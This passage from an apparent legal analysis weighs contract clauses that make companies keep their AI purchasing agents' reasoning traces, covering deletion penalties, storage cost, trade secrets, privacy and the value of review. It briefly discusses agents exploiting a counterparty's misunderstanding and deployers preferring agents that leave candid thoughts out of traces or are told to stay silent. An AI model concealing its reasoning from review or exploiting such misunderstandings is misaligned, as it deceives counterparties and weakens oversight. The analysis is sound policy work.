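In the second case, the reviewer would find the buyer's note about the supplier's fiscal calendar and disclose it. The buyer could not then hold the supplier to a September deadline. If the buyer had deleted its trace, the supplier could use its own website log to show that the buyer's agent had opened the page with the calendar. The presumption would then apply, and the buyer would have to prove that its agent had not worked out the supplier's meaning.

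In the warranty cases, the clause rewards record-keeping. A supplier whose agent honestly confused two products owes $16,000 if it can produce the trace and $60,000 if it carelessly deleted the trace, so keeping it saves $44,000. A supplier whose manager knowingly approved the false figure owes $60,000 either way, so it gains nothing by deleting the trace.

### Cost, secrecy and personal data

Storage itself should be cheap. A trace of 50,000 words takes up roughly 300 kilobytes, so a supplier with 5,000 orders a year would store about 1.5 gigabytes. Securing and searching the files costs more, particularly if the agent also saves every document it reads. The companies could apply the clause only to orders above a certain value. Fisher and McCormack similarly argue that a $20 purchase and a $5 million contract do not need the same safeguards.

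Trade secrets are a stronger objection. A buyer's trace may contain the highest price it would pay and a rival supplier's offer, which the supplier could exploit in later negotiations. Hashes and private review limit the exposure, but the passage that settles the dispute may also contain the secret. The contract could let the reviewer disclose that passage only to the companies' outside lawyers.

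Traces may also contain personal data, such as an employee's messages or a sales representative's name. AP2's designers treat users' prompts as sensitive information that the protocol should protect. Two companies cannot waive other people's privacy rights by contract, and European law generally requires a company to delete personal data once it no longer needs them. Deleting one name from a trace would change the trace's hash, but if the software had hashed each passage separately, the company could remove the passage containing the name and still prove that the rest was original.

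### More arguments about unreliable records

The most serious objection to the combined clause is that it gives lawyers more to argue about. They could dispute whether a company took reasonable care of a file, or whether a vague sentence counts as noting the other side's meaning. Hoffman's clause avoids much of the expense of arguing such disputes.

Suppose a review costs $3,000 and reveals a decisive note in 5% of disputes like the one over the sensors. A hundred reviews would cost $300,000 and change who bears the losses in five disputes, which total $300,000. If two companies expect to be on each side equally often, they gain little from moving that money between them and might prefer to save the fees. The review is worth more if it discourages agents from exploiting misunderstandings, or if the stored traces help engineers and investigators. Those benefits are hard to price, and some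 go to people who did not sign the contract.

Traces are incomplete, so a reviewer who finds no relevant passage has not shown that the agent was unaware. Paragraph 3 also gives deployers a reason to prefer agents that leave such thoughts out of their traces, because one candid sentence could cost the buyer $60,000.

A further term could reduce that danger by requiring an agent to ask about any possible misunderstanding it notices before accepting. If the buyer's agent had asked "Do you mean 30 September or 31 October?", both companies would have had the answer in their messages, and nobody would have needed either trace to interpret the date. A deployer could still instruct its agent to stay silent, but that instruction would be in the prompt, which paragraph 1 requires the deployer to keep.
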